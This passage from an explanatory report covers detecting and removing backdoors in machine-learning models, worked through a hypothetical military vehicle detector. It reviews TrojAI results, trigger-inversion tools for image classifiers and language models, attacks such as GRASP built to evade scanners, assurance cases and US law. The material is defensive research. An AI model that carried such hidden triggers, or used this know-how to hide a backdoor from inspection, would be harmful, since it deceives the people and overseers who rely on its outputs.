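Suppose a supplier delivers the vehicle detector as a finished file, without its training data or code. A clean detector and a backdoored one can be equally accurate on held-out images, because none of those images contains the orange square that triggers the backdoor.

Testers could paste markings onto pictures of lorries and see whether the detector's label changes. This is feasible for simple markings. Sixteen colours, ten shapes, five sizes and 20 positions make 16,000 combinations, and a detector that processes 100 images a second could try each one on 20 pictures of lorries in under an hour. But a patterned patch of only five by five pixels, in the same 16 colours, has about 10³⁰ variants. Testers cannot try them all, so they need methods that use the model's parameters to narrow the search.

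### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop such methods. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results. TrojAI assumed that a buyer receives a trained model but has little or no access to its training data.

The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest were malware classifiers with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round of the competition covered one kind of model. Teams from universities and companies received some of the models for practice and wrote software to estimate the probability that a model had a backdoor.

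The teams then sent their software to NIST, which ran it on new models on machines without a network connection, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand. Later rounds came with fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model.

Backdoored models had to perform well on ordinary inputs to qualify for a round. The organisers also tried to make all the models accurate and hard to fool with evasion attacks, because early detectors often misclassified badly trained models as backdoored. The main score eventually became the AUROC, which here measures how well a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones. Guessing again gives 0.5.

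### Weight analysis

Weight analysis checks a model's parameters, or weights, for statistical oddities without running the model. The defender first collects reference models of the same kind, some clean and some with deliberate backdoors. For each layer of each model, the defender calculates figures such as the smallest, largest and average parameter and the spread of the parameters. A classifier learns which figures separate the two groups, and the defender applies it to the suspect model.

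One TrojAI method used the parameters themselves instead of summary figures:

P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · T + b))

Here T is a list of the model's parameters, and w and b are numbers that the classifier learns from the reference models. A model has far more parameters than there are reference models, so the software keeps only the 1,000 most informative parameters.

The order of the parameters also causes difficulty, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the model's output. Models trained from different random starting points therefore can't be compared position by position. Sorting the parameters within each layer helps. On one set of small image classifiers trained from scratch, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87. Models fine-tuned from a common pretrained model already have their parameters in matching order, so sorting them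 can discard useful information. For one such group, it lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

A method from the University of California San Diego can work without reference models. If a trigger forces one label on any image, that label has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and its parameters in the last layer add up to an unusually large sum. Dixon's Q test measures how far the largest sum stands out:

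Q = (largest sum − second largest) / (largest sum − smallest)

If five vehicle labels had sums of 10, 11, 12, 12 and 20, Q would be 8/10, or 0.8, which is above the 0.71 threshold for significance at the 5% level with five values. But the orange square only has to make the model label lorries as military trucks, not every object, so the sum for that label might stand out less.

Weight analysis is quick once the reference models exist, but a programme has to train them first. According to Reese and colleagues, even a simple TrojAI model took 5 to 10 hours to train on one powerful graphics processor. In one experiment with very small networks, 20 reference models were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. At that rate, training 20 vehicle detectors would take at least 100 to 200 hours, and 20 might not be enough because larger models are harder to classify. A backdoor in a larger model can spread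 over more parameters, so it changes each one less.

The method also produces only a probability and doesn't reveal the trigger, so testers can't confirm the result by trying the trigger on the model. An attacker who knows the method may be able to adjust the parameters until they look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the wrong answer and works back to a pattern that causes it. To test whether something can make lorries pass as military trucks, the software takes some clean pictures of lorries and adds a faint random patch to each. It calculates how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of "military truck", changes the pixels accordingly and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for the mask m and the colours δ that minimise

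(1/n) Σ ℓ(f((1 − m) · xᵢ + m · δ; θ), t) + λ|m|

where t is the target label, m sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, |m| is the patch's total size and λ is the penalty on size. This resembles training, except that the parameters θ stay fixed and the picture changes. A large enough patch can change almost any label, since it could simply be a picture of a truck. A backdoor is likely if a very small patch works on nearly every lorry.

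The defender doesn't know which labels the attacker chose, so the software has to repeat the search for every ordered pair of labels. Ten labels make 90 pairs, and 80 labels make 6,320. A TrojAI tool called K-Arm switches between labels and concentrates on those whose patches are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier tools.

Object detectors such as the vehicle detector take longer to scan because one picture can contain many objects, and the model proposes many boxes for each. Existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team led by Purdue University, finished in a few hundred seconds. It first picks the pairs of labels that look most promising, then tries to change every box at once, and after a few steps concentrates on the boxes that respond most. It also restricts the patch to polygons,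 because an attacker who wants to fool a camera needs a patch that fits on a real object.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. It can miss a trigger that resembles ordinary features, or several triggers that lead to the same label. One TrojAI team designed an attack, GRASP, that changes how the model responds near the trigger so that trigger inversion fails to find it.

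### Results by type of model

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in six rounds.

| Type of model | Date of round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
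| Network-traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two rounds of object detectors are the most relevant to the vehicle detector. The first used two model designs and one dataset, so the reference models closely resembled the test models. The second used several datasets and a wider range of designs. The method that works directly on the parameters scored 0.96 in the first round but at most 0.56 in the second, hardly better than guessing. ODSCAN's score fell only slightly. A programme with many reference detectors of exactly the same design could reasonably start with weight analysis, but trigger inversion is the better choice for other programmes.

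Many detectors had learned the peculiarities of their practice models. To measure this, the organisers took submissions from three early image-classifier rounds and ran them on the models from the other rounds. One team's software did well in its own round and poorly in the other two, although all three involved the same task. Another team's first submissions to the last of these rounds did very well on the practice models but poorly on unseen ones, though later versions reduced the gap. Scores on a second hidden set of models were about as good as on the first, so there was no sign that teams had also tuned their software to the hidden test models by submitting repeatedly.

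Methods carried over even less well between kinds of data. Trigger inversion for images adjusts pixels in small steps, which isn't possible with words, so the method has to be redesigned for text. The Purdue team's text tool, PICCOLO, represents each unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It adjusts those probabilities gradually, then tests the most likely words. PICCOLO reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

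Weight-based methods don't need to process words or pixels, but they also transferred poorly. One method, which analysed how triggered inputs would change the parameters, scored 0.90 on image classifiers, 0.91 on malware detectors for PDF files and 0.51 on the February 2023 object detectors. A programme can't assume that a good result on one kind of model holds for another.

Combining methods improved the predictions. In one early round, the organisers found that a combination of five detectors from three teams had a log loss of 0.149, compared with 0.233 for the best combination from a single team. Log loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability a detector gave to the correct answer, so these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 86% and 79%.

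### Large language models

Language models have far more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. BAIT, another tool from the Purdue team, therefore searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence also makes each word of that sentence a strong predictor of the next. BAIT takes each of the 32,000 tokens in turn, adds it to the end of each of a set of ordinary prompts as the first word of the answer, and checks whether the model continues with the same words every time.

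BAIT had an AUROC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round, but that round had only 12 test models, and every backdoor's trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers later ran the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on backdoored models whose triggers worked less often, and some of the detectors did much worse. An attacker might well accept a less reliable trigger if the system will see it many times. BAIT also depends on a fixed output, so it would have little to detect if the trigger made a model give subtly bad advice in different words each time.

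Reese and colleagues call today's large language models a "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. They point to the number of possible inputs and to triggers that are ideas rather than particular words, such as the topic of computer science in one experiment they cite. The perfect scores don't contradict this judgement, because the models in that round had fixed triggers and fixed outputs.

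Later work has improved detection in a narrower setting. *CSO-LLM* (June 2026) tests trigger inversion on language models with up to 4 billion parameters, trained to classify short texts. Its new method recovered the triggers far better than older methods, which often recovered a one-token trigger but did much worse with the three-token phrase "Tell me seriously". Finding a trigger topic in a large assistant is still much harder than recovering three fixed tokens from a small classifier.

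### Natural trojans

A model can have a trigger that nobody planted. If most of the cows in a training set stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. TrojAI's organisers call such weaknesses natural trojans. Similarly, the vehicle detector could learn that a canvas cover means "military truck" and then misclassify any civilian lorry that has one.

Scanners also find triggers that nobody planted, and success rates don't reliably distinguish these from planted ones. According to Reese and colleagues, some patches fool honestly trained object detectors on more than half of pictures. When ODSCAN searches for a planted trigger, it often recovers only an approximate copy, which works on 50–70% of pictures.

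A positive result is therefore weaker evidence of sabotage than a scanner's accuracy suggests. ODSCAN was right about 94% of the time on 594 models, about half of which had backdoors. Suppose its errors are equally common in both directions, and that attackers have sabotaged one in 100 of the detectors that a programme buys. Then

P(sabotage | trigger found) = (0.01 × 0.94) / (0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.06) ≈ 14%

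and most of the detectors in which ODSCAN finds a trigger are honest.

A TrojAI tool called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It first finds the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between clean pictures of lorries and trucks, make the model mistake each for the other. These neurons represent the differences the model has learned, such as the shape of the cargo bed. Ex-Ray then compares lorries with and without the recovered patch in the same way. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

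Ex-Ray would probably miss a trigger that the enemy had planted by painting orange squares on its own trucks before the quarterly retraining. If the clean pictures came from the same flights, the square would be one of the real differences between trucks and lorries, so the trigger would look natural.

If the programme has the training data, it can also search the data for the recovered marking. Finding 250 lorries with orange squares and false labels would be strong evidence of sabotage. If the search found none, a natural trojan would be more likely, although somebody could have added the squares through the training code.

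This search works only if people can tell what the recovered marking shows. In a 2024 competition, teams recovered 16 triggers from one image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each from a list of eight options. With the pictures from one of the best entries, 92% recognised a clownfish and 45% a green star, but only 17% recognised a strawberry, when guessing would give 12.5%. Even fewer recognised some of the triggers that changed the style of the whole picture.

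The origin of a trigger matters less to the people who use the detector, because an enemy that discovers a natural trojan can paint its trigger on a lorry as easily as a trigger the enemy planted.

### Removing a backdoor

TrojAI's later rounds tested whether defenders could repair a model instead of discarding it. The organisers scored each repair by its fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before)

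If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 18% and accuracy from 95% to 90%, the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. For a clean model the first factor is set to 1, so the score falls only if the repair lowers the model's accuracy.

Repairs worked fairly well on image classifiers. Pruning, which deletes some of the parameters, had a fidelity of only 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%. The best method had a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (Reese and colleagues give both figures) and reduced the attack's success rate to 7% of triggered images. This method uses a second network that compares the model's activations on each new image with those on 300 reference images and corrects them where necessary. The team trained this network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. Few programmes will have that many example classifiers, and the method leaves the backdoor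 in the original model's parameters.

SEAM changes the model's parameters and works without knowledge of the trigger. It first trains the model on clean images with random labels, until the model can no longer perform its proper task and no longer responds to the trigger. It then retrains the model on the task with a small set of correctly labelled images, and the vehicle programme could use its trusted reference set for this step. If defenders have recovered the trigger, they can use it in the repair. One team did this with text models and reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

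Repairs to large language models were much less successful. At the end of 2024, the best entry in that round had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time on average. The sample software that NIST had given the teams scored 0.45. Another entry reduced attack success to about 41%, but the repaired models then answered only 25% of questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Further safety training isn't dependable either. In an earlier study that Reese and colleagues review, it sometimes taught language models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to notice.

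Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. In June 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* offered what its subtitle calls "a path toward" removing unknown triggers from language models, which is the hardest version of the problem.

### Voting among separately trained models

A programme that trains its own detector can limit the influence of each tampered image during training. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. A hash of each labelled image determines which part it goes into. An image an attacker adds can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

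This leads to a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the tampering is. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can't change as long as

number of added images < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a lorry with an orange square, and "civilian lorry" wins by 35 votes to 15. Each added image can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two, so the attacker needs at least ten images to force a tie at 25 each. A tie goes to whichever label comes first in a fixed order, which could change the result, so the guarantee covers only nine images. Relabelling an existing image can count twice, because the new label may move the image to a different part of the training data and so affect two models.

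The 250 tampered images in the vehicle dataset far exceed this limit. To guarantee the right answer despite all of them, the programme would need at least 501 models, all voting for "civilian lorry". Each model would have only about 200 training images, 40 of them labelled "military truck", and models trained on so little data would rarely all agree.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added training images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the guarantee held against only nine. Digits are simple enough for a model to learn from very few examples. Drone images are probably harder to learn than either. A much better guarantee may not be possible. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, voting of this kind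 comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this assumes the trigger would not work on models trained on clean data. A natural trojan breaks that assumption. So does a backdoor in a shared pretrained model, because its trigger could change all 50 votes at once.

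Voting may still protect the detector when the guarantee doesn't apply. If the hash spreads the 250 tampered images evenly, each of the 50 models trains on 2,000 images, about five of them tampered, which is still one in 400. But if a backdoor in a detector requires a certain number of tampered examples rather than a certain share, as it did in Souly and colleagues' language models, five may be too few for any of the models to learn it. Training the 50 models would take about as much computing as training one model on the whole set, but running them takes 50 times as much as running one, which may be too much for a drone's processor.

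## Deciding whether to trust the system, and what to do when a check fails

Suppose the vehicle detector recognises 95% of military trucks in its final test and mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for military trucks. Those figures apply to the detector on a drone only if the drone runs the model that the testers measured and the test images resemble what the drone will see. The second condition fails if the enemy has planted a backdoor and paints the trigger on its vehicles.

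The difference could be large. Imagine that the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military trucks and 800 are civilian lorries. An untampered detector reports 190 of the trucks and 40 of the lorries as military trucks, so 83% of its reports are right. A backdoored detector would get the same score in the final test. But if the enemy has painted orange squares on 100 of the lorries and the backdoor works on 90 of them, the detector reports those 90, 35 of the other 700 lorries and the same 190 trucks, so only 60% of its reports are right.

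Signatures link the file on the drone to the one that passed the test, records link that file to particular data and code, and inspections give some reason to trust the data. None of these pipeline security measures improves a detector that was trained without tampering but confuses lorries with trucks in fog.

### An assurance case for the vehicle detector

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with the evidence for each step and a list of what the evidence does not establish. The development team normally writes it before release, and someone outside the team should look for flaws in it.

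The main claim has to be narrow enough to test. A suitable claim is that version 8 of the detector, on this type of drone and in this theatre, contains no tampering that would make it misreport vehicles; "the detector is secure" is too vague. The narrower claim depends on six supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The drone runs the approved model | Signed model file, verified boot | Stolen signing keys, compromised hardware |
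| The recorded data and code produced that model | Component inventory, repeated stretches of training | Stretches that nobody repeated |
| The code and libraries are clean | Two-person review, fixed versions, isolated builds | Malicious library code that nobody has read |
| The data has not changed since acceptance | Signed root hash, outside log | Insiders who can approve changes |
| The data was clean on acceptance | Random sample, comparison with trusted data, screening | Clean-label poisoning, trucks the enemy painted |
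| The pretrained model is clean | Supplier's records, trigger inversion | Triggers that the software can't recover |

If any of these claims is false, the main claim may be false too. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual chances of being false. If the claim about the delivered data has a 1% chance of being false and the claim about the file on the drone has a 0.01% chance, better signatures will hardly change the total. A programme will tend to have excellent evidence for whatever software can check and much weaker evidence about the delivered data and the pretrained model, so a reviewer should start with the data and the model.

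Someone also has to decide what to do about each gap. For example, the checks can't rule out that the enemy painted its own trucks before the last retraining. The official who approves the release might therefore sign the case with a condition that the detector may be used to suggest where to look but not to confirm a target.

An assurance case covers one version of the system. Quarterly retraining on 5,000 new images calls for a new sample and new model tests, although much of the evidence about the older data and the hardware still applies. The programme should also reopen the case if a supplier reports a break-in or the drones move to a new theatre.

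### How much several checks add

Suppose the programme runs three checks on its data. Inspectors examine a random sample, which misses tampering 5% of the time. A screen misses it 50% of the time, and a comparison with trusted data misses it 60% of the time. These rates are assumed. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss the tampering is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015

or 1.5%. But if every attack that gets past the inspectors also gets past the screen and the comparison, the chance is 5%, and the two weaker checks have added nothing. The joint figure can't exceed the miss rate of the best check, so 5% is the upper limit.

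The checks probably do share blind spots, such as clean-label poisoning. Suppose 4% of attacks are invisible to all three checks, which fail independently on the other 96%. To have the same overall miss rates as before, they must miss about 1%, 48% and 58% of the visible attacks. Then

P(all miss) ≈ 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01 × 0.48 × 0.58 ≈ 0.043

which is close to the upper limit.

This affects which check a programme should add next. A fourth check that caught 90% of the visible attacks and none of the invisible ones would only reduce the figure from 4.3% to 4.0%. One that caught half of the invisible attacks and nothing else would reduce it to 2.3%, even though it would miss 98% of all tampering. Trigger inversion is a reasonable candidate because it examines the finished model instead of the images.

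Testers can measure the overlap between checks by attacking copies of the dataset. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls for red teams, who play the attacker, to find likely attacks for testers to use. Suppose a red team poisons 20 copies by different methods, and every copy fails at least one check. If the 20 are a fair sample of possible attacks, the programme can be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of attacks would escape all the checks. Confirming a figure of 1.5% would take about 200 attacks with no escapes. Few programmes will run that many, so 5% is the safer number to put in an assurance case.

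### What a passed check proves

How far a passed check should reassure anyone depends on how likely tampering was beforehand. If p is that prior probability and m is the chance that the check misses tampering, then

P(tampered | passed) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

This calculation assumes that a clean system always passes, so it ignores false alarms. If the prior probability of tampering is 2%, passing a check that misses 5% of tampering lowers it to about 0.1%, while passing one that misses 60% lowers it only to about 1.2%.

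| Prior chance of tampering | After passing a check that misses 5% | After passing a check that misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 13% |

Nobody knows the prior probability that a military detector has been tampered with, because there are no confirmed public cases to estimate it from. A programme can still judge it roughly from the system's value to an enemy, the number of outsiders who handled the data and any intelligence about the suppliers. Since reasonable people will disagree, the assurance case should give the result for several priors. If a commander would use the detector at all of them, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

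Passing a check lowers the probability only of tampering that the check can detect. A signature check can't detect squares that the enemy painted on its own trucks, so its miss rate m for that attack is 1, and a prior probability of 2% stays at 2%.

When a check fails, the probability of tampering depends partly on the check's false-alarm rate. The formula for the share of a screen's flags that are right also gives this probability, with the prior probability of tampering in place of the tampered share. If the prior is 2% and the miss rate is 5%, the probability of tampering after a failed check is about 16% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and about 66% with a rate of 1%. A failed statistical check with a 10% false-alarm rate is a good reason to hold back a delivery while inspectors examine it. A changed hash in an archive of fixed files has few innocent explanations, so it justifies a full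 investigation.

### What to do when a check fails

Suppose version 8 is on the drones and staff are preparing version 9 when an inspector finds three images of lorries with orange squares, all falsely labelled "military truck".

Staff should stop training version 9 at once, block any automatic release, and stop using version 8 to suggest labels for new images. These steps cause little disruption, because the drones can keep running version 8 while the programme decides what to do about that version.

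Nobody should correct the three labels yet, because they are evidence. Investigators copy the dataset, logs, code, settings, training snapshots and model files to read-only storage, then hash and sign the copies. They also copy the memory of the training computers before anyone shuts them down, since a script that alters images in memory may leave little other trace. An insider who hears about the discovery might delete files, so suspending everybody's write access is safer than singling out a suspect.

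The next task is to find which versions are affected. Suppose a search for the orange marking finds 250 images, and the earliest arrived in time for version 6. The inventory then shows that versions 6, 7 and 8 were all trained on some of them. Any model that another team fine-tuned from one of these versions is also suspect, as is any programme that bought data from the same supplier.

The baseline helps investigators trace the source of the tampering. If the 250 images and labels match the record from the day of acceptance, the tampering happened earlier, perhaps at the labelling contractor. If they don't match, somebody changed them in storage, and the log shows between which two versions. A trigger scan may also find a backdoor when the data contains no marked images. Investigators would then suspect the training code, the pretrained model or the model file, and can narrow this down by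 training a new model on a clean computer. If the new model also responds to the trigger, the backdoor came from something both models share, such as the recorded code or the pretrained model.

Hershkovitz considers methods for attributing an attack immature and costly, so the programme shouldn't wait to identify the attacker before restoring the service. It does need to know when the attacker first had access. Suppose the records show that an intruder has been using an annotator's account since the deliveries for version 5. None of the 250 images went into version 5, but the intruder could already have been entering other false labels, so the last trusted version is version 4.

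The drones reject older versions, so going back to version 4 requires the custodian to sign it again under a new version number. Version 4 is also a year older than version 8, and its training data doesn't include the trucks that have appeared since. Testers should measure its performance on recent trusted images before operators rely on it.

Meanwhile, the team prepares clean data for retraining. Removing the 250 known images isn't enough, because the intruder may have used other markings. Staff also have to relabel every image that passed through the account, without seeing the old labels. If there are 5,000, this takes one person about 42 hours. They must then recheck every label that versions 5 to 8 suggested. Unless the pretrained model is also suspect, training should restart from it rather than from version 8, because existing methods can't reliably remove a backdoor.

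Testers then run the usual tests on the new model and repeat the check that failed. They should also test the known trigger, an orange square, by running the detector on each of 300 pictures of lorries with and without it. If the square never changes the answer, they can be 95% confident that it changes fewer than 1% of answers on similar pictures. Painting the square on a real lorry and filming it from a drone would show whether the result holds outdoors.

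Operators should get a short warning as soon as a version in service comes under suspicion, and a full notice once the replacement is ready. The full notice lists the affected versions and dates, the kind of error to expect and the limits of the replacement. It should also include a request to review past reports, because false sightings from versions 5 to 8 may already be in target lists and intelligence databases. A wide warning may reveal to the enemy that the programme has found the trigger, which is a reason to limit who receives the details, but the people who act on the detector's reports must receive them.

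### Using a suspect detector or none

Between the discovery and the replacement, a commander may have to choose between a suspect detector and no detector. Let q be the probability that the detector has a backdoor, B the benefit of using a clean detector compared with having none, and H the harm of using a backdoored one. Using it is better on average if

(1 − q)B > qH, or q < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 50 times the benefit, the threshold is about 2%. The commander should therefore keep using a detector that passed its check, for which the probability calculated above is 0.1% or 1.2%, and switch off one that failed, for which the probability is 16%.

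The threshold depends on what people do with the reports. Suppose an analyst checks each reported truck with another sensor and catches nine out of ten false reports. If that cuts the harm to five times the benefit, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the detector with a 16% chance of having a backdoor is barely usable. However, the analyst should judge the vehicle before seeing the detector's label, as in blind double labelling.

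A commander could also use the suspect detector only to decide where to point a camera. This limits the damage from a backdoor that makes the detector label lorries as trucks, since a person looks at each vehicle before anyone acts. It does not protect against a backdoor that hides real trucks, because the camera would never turn towards them.

Working without the detector has its own dangers. Tired analysts miss vehicles, and for troops under attack, a delay of several minutes may be worse than a small risk of sabotage. A larger B raises the threshold. The law of armed conflict also requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify that a target is military, even when the formula gives a favourable average.

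### False alarms and unfounded distrust

If a programme runs one check a month with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Withdrawing the detector after each false alarm would leave units without it for no reason, and staff who see several false alarms may start to ignore alarms. A better rule is to pause training on any alarm, but withdraw a fielded version only when a second, different check supports the first or inspectors find tampering.

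An enemy can gain from distrust even without a working backdoor. According to Hershkovitz, when commanders are unsure whether an AI system's recommendations reflect reality or manipulation, operations slow down and the enemy gains the initiative. An enemy could therefore plant a few crude false labels that inspectors are sure to find, or just claim to have poisoned the dataset. Good records limit the damage because staff can show which versions were trained on the suspect images, rather than having to suspect every version.

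Operators can trust the detector too much or too little, so telling them only that it is "trusted" or "approved" doesn't help much. They need to know how often it is right about each kind of vehicle, under what conditions testers measured this, and which kinds of tampering the checks could have missed. They can then rely on it more for counting vehicles on an empty road than for picking out one truck among marked lorries.

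Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI outputs are plausible but unreliable. For the vehicle detector, one group of operators could use a simulated detector with a hidden backdoor, while a second group used a clean one after hearing that it might be compromised. The share of false reports that the first group accepted would measure excessive trust, and the share of correct reports that the second group rejected would measure unfounded distrust. Testing for unfounded distrust is just as important, because a unit that has only practised suspicion may reject a good system when it needs one.

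### Preventing tampering or planning for it

Hershkovitz argues that the people responsible for military missions should assume that some poisoning will occur. Because no single layer of defence can reliably prevent it, he says, they should aim for resilience to partial compromise rather than absolute prevention. The National Academies instead start with strong cyber defence, which they call the first line of defence against many, and probably most, attacks on AI. They note that familiar threats such as software flaws and insiders often outweigh the new ones.

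The two positions have more in common than this suggests. The National Academies also want defence in depth, since testers can't try every possible breach. They say testing every possible trigger is intractable, and that camouflage and deception can poison training data despite strong cyber defences. The two positions differ mainly on where to spend money first.

How much to spend on cyber defence rather than on inspection and choosing suppliers depends on how an attacker would get in. Suppose three quarters of the assumed 2% chance of tampering comes from stolen access and the rest from suppliers and painted trucks. Perfect cyber defence would reduce the total to 0.5%, but could not reduce it further. A programme that collects all its own images has more to gain from protecting its network, while one that relies on public datasets and outside annotators should put more into inspection and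 choosing its suppliers.

Hershkovitz's assumption is a sensible basis for planning, but it isn't a finding about how often poisoning happens. It justifies inexpensive preparations such as keeping old model versions, logs and a trusted reference set, but treating a particular detector as compromised still requires evidence.

The National Academies also propose software that monitors the model in use and reacts when its performance drops. Testers would simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, then check whether the monitor detects the failure. In the example with 1,000 vehicles, the backdoor raises the number of reported trucks from 230 to 315, which a monitor might detect. But a real convoy would also raise the count, and three marked trucks would probably not set off an alarm. A monitor is therefore much better at catching a general decline in performance than a backdoor that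 is rarely triggered.

### What US law requires

Congress addressed these problems in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must cover model tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that run malicious code when loaded. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and require staff training. A report to Congress on current practices and their gaps was due by 31 August 2026.

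*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which deals with procurement, explicitly names data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it under section 1512 instead, but that section doesn't mention it. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build a security framework that covers insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and then to put the requirements into its contract rules. What contractors must protect includes the training data, source code, model parameters and the software used to evaluate the system, so the requirements would cover most of the vehicle detector's pipeline.

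The Pentagon also has to weigh the benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development. The framework gives priority to the most capable systems, and its requirements must be proportional to the risk. A small model that detects vehicles might therefore face lighter rules than a large language model, even if the detector's mistakes could lead directly to a strike.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) required the Pentagon to form a team from across the department by 1 June 2026, and gives that team until 1 June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their documentation, testing and security. The Pentagon then has to assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must be used by at least 500 people in the department each year and meet other conditions, so a detector with 200 operators would be exempt from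 this assessment however dangerous its errors were.

As of November 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the section 1512 policy or the section 1513 framework. The law requires an update to Congress by 16 June but sets no deadline for the framework, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. That date has passed, as the Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets* points out. The Pentagon may have sent Congress the update and the August report without releasing them, so the lack of a public copy doesn't prove it missed the deadlines.

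Some indirect evidence suggests that older guidance still applies. A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, it refers developers of proprietary software to the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), which predates the act. The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use to generate or test software. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that the department must protect its automated software pipelines as critical infrastructure and keep software bills of materials. These rules would help an investigator trace a malicious library, but they don't include a method for inspecting 100,000 training images.

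Congress wanted the Pentagon to build the procurement framework on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security. On 13 July 2026, however, the Department of War (2026) suspended CMMC's second phase, due to begin in November, and announced a review meant to reduce the burden on companies. That phase would have required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to pass an independent assessment, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Self-assessment continues, and contractors must still report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It is less clear whether false labels from an authorised annotator count as a cyber incident, so a contract for training data should define them as one.

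A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also requires contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that national-security agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). A clause can't stop an adversary, but it could oblige a supplier to accept signed releases and outside audits.

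Two proposals would expand reporting. A House Armed Services Committee draft for the 2027 defence act includes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The House has passed its version of the act, but the Senate had not begun floor debate by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A separate Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to report acute national-security risks within 72 hours and disclose known or suspected manipulation of their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would apply to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. Most labelling contractors would fall well below those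 thresholds.

Britain has a longer tradition of asking contractors for a safety argument as well as controls. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056 requires them to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, extends assurance to the whole life of an AI system and covers security as well as safety. A safety case deals mainly with accidents, so the vehicle detector's developers would have to add the claims about deliberate tampering.

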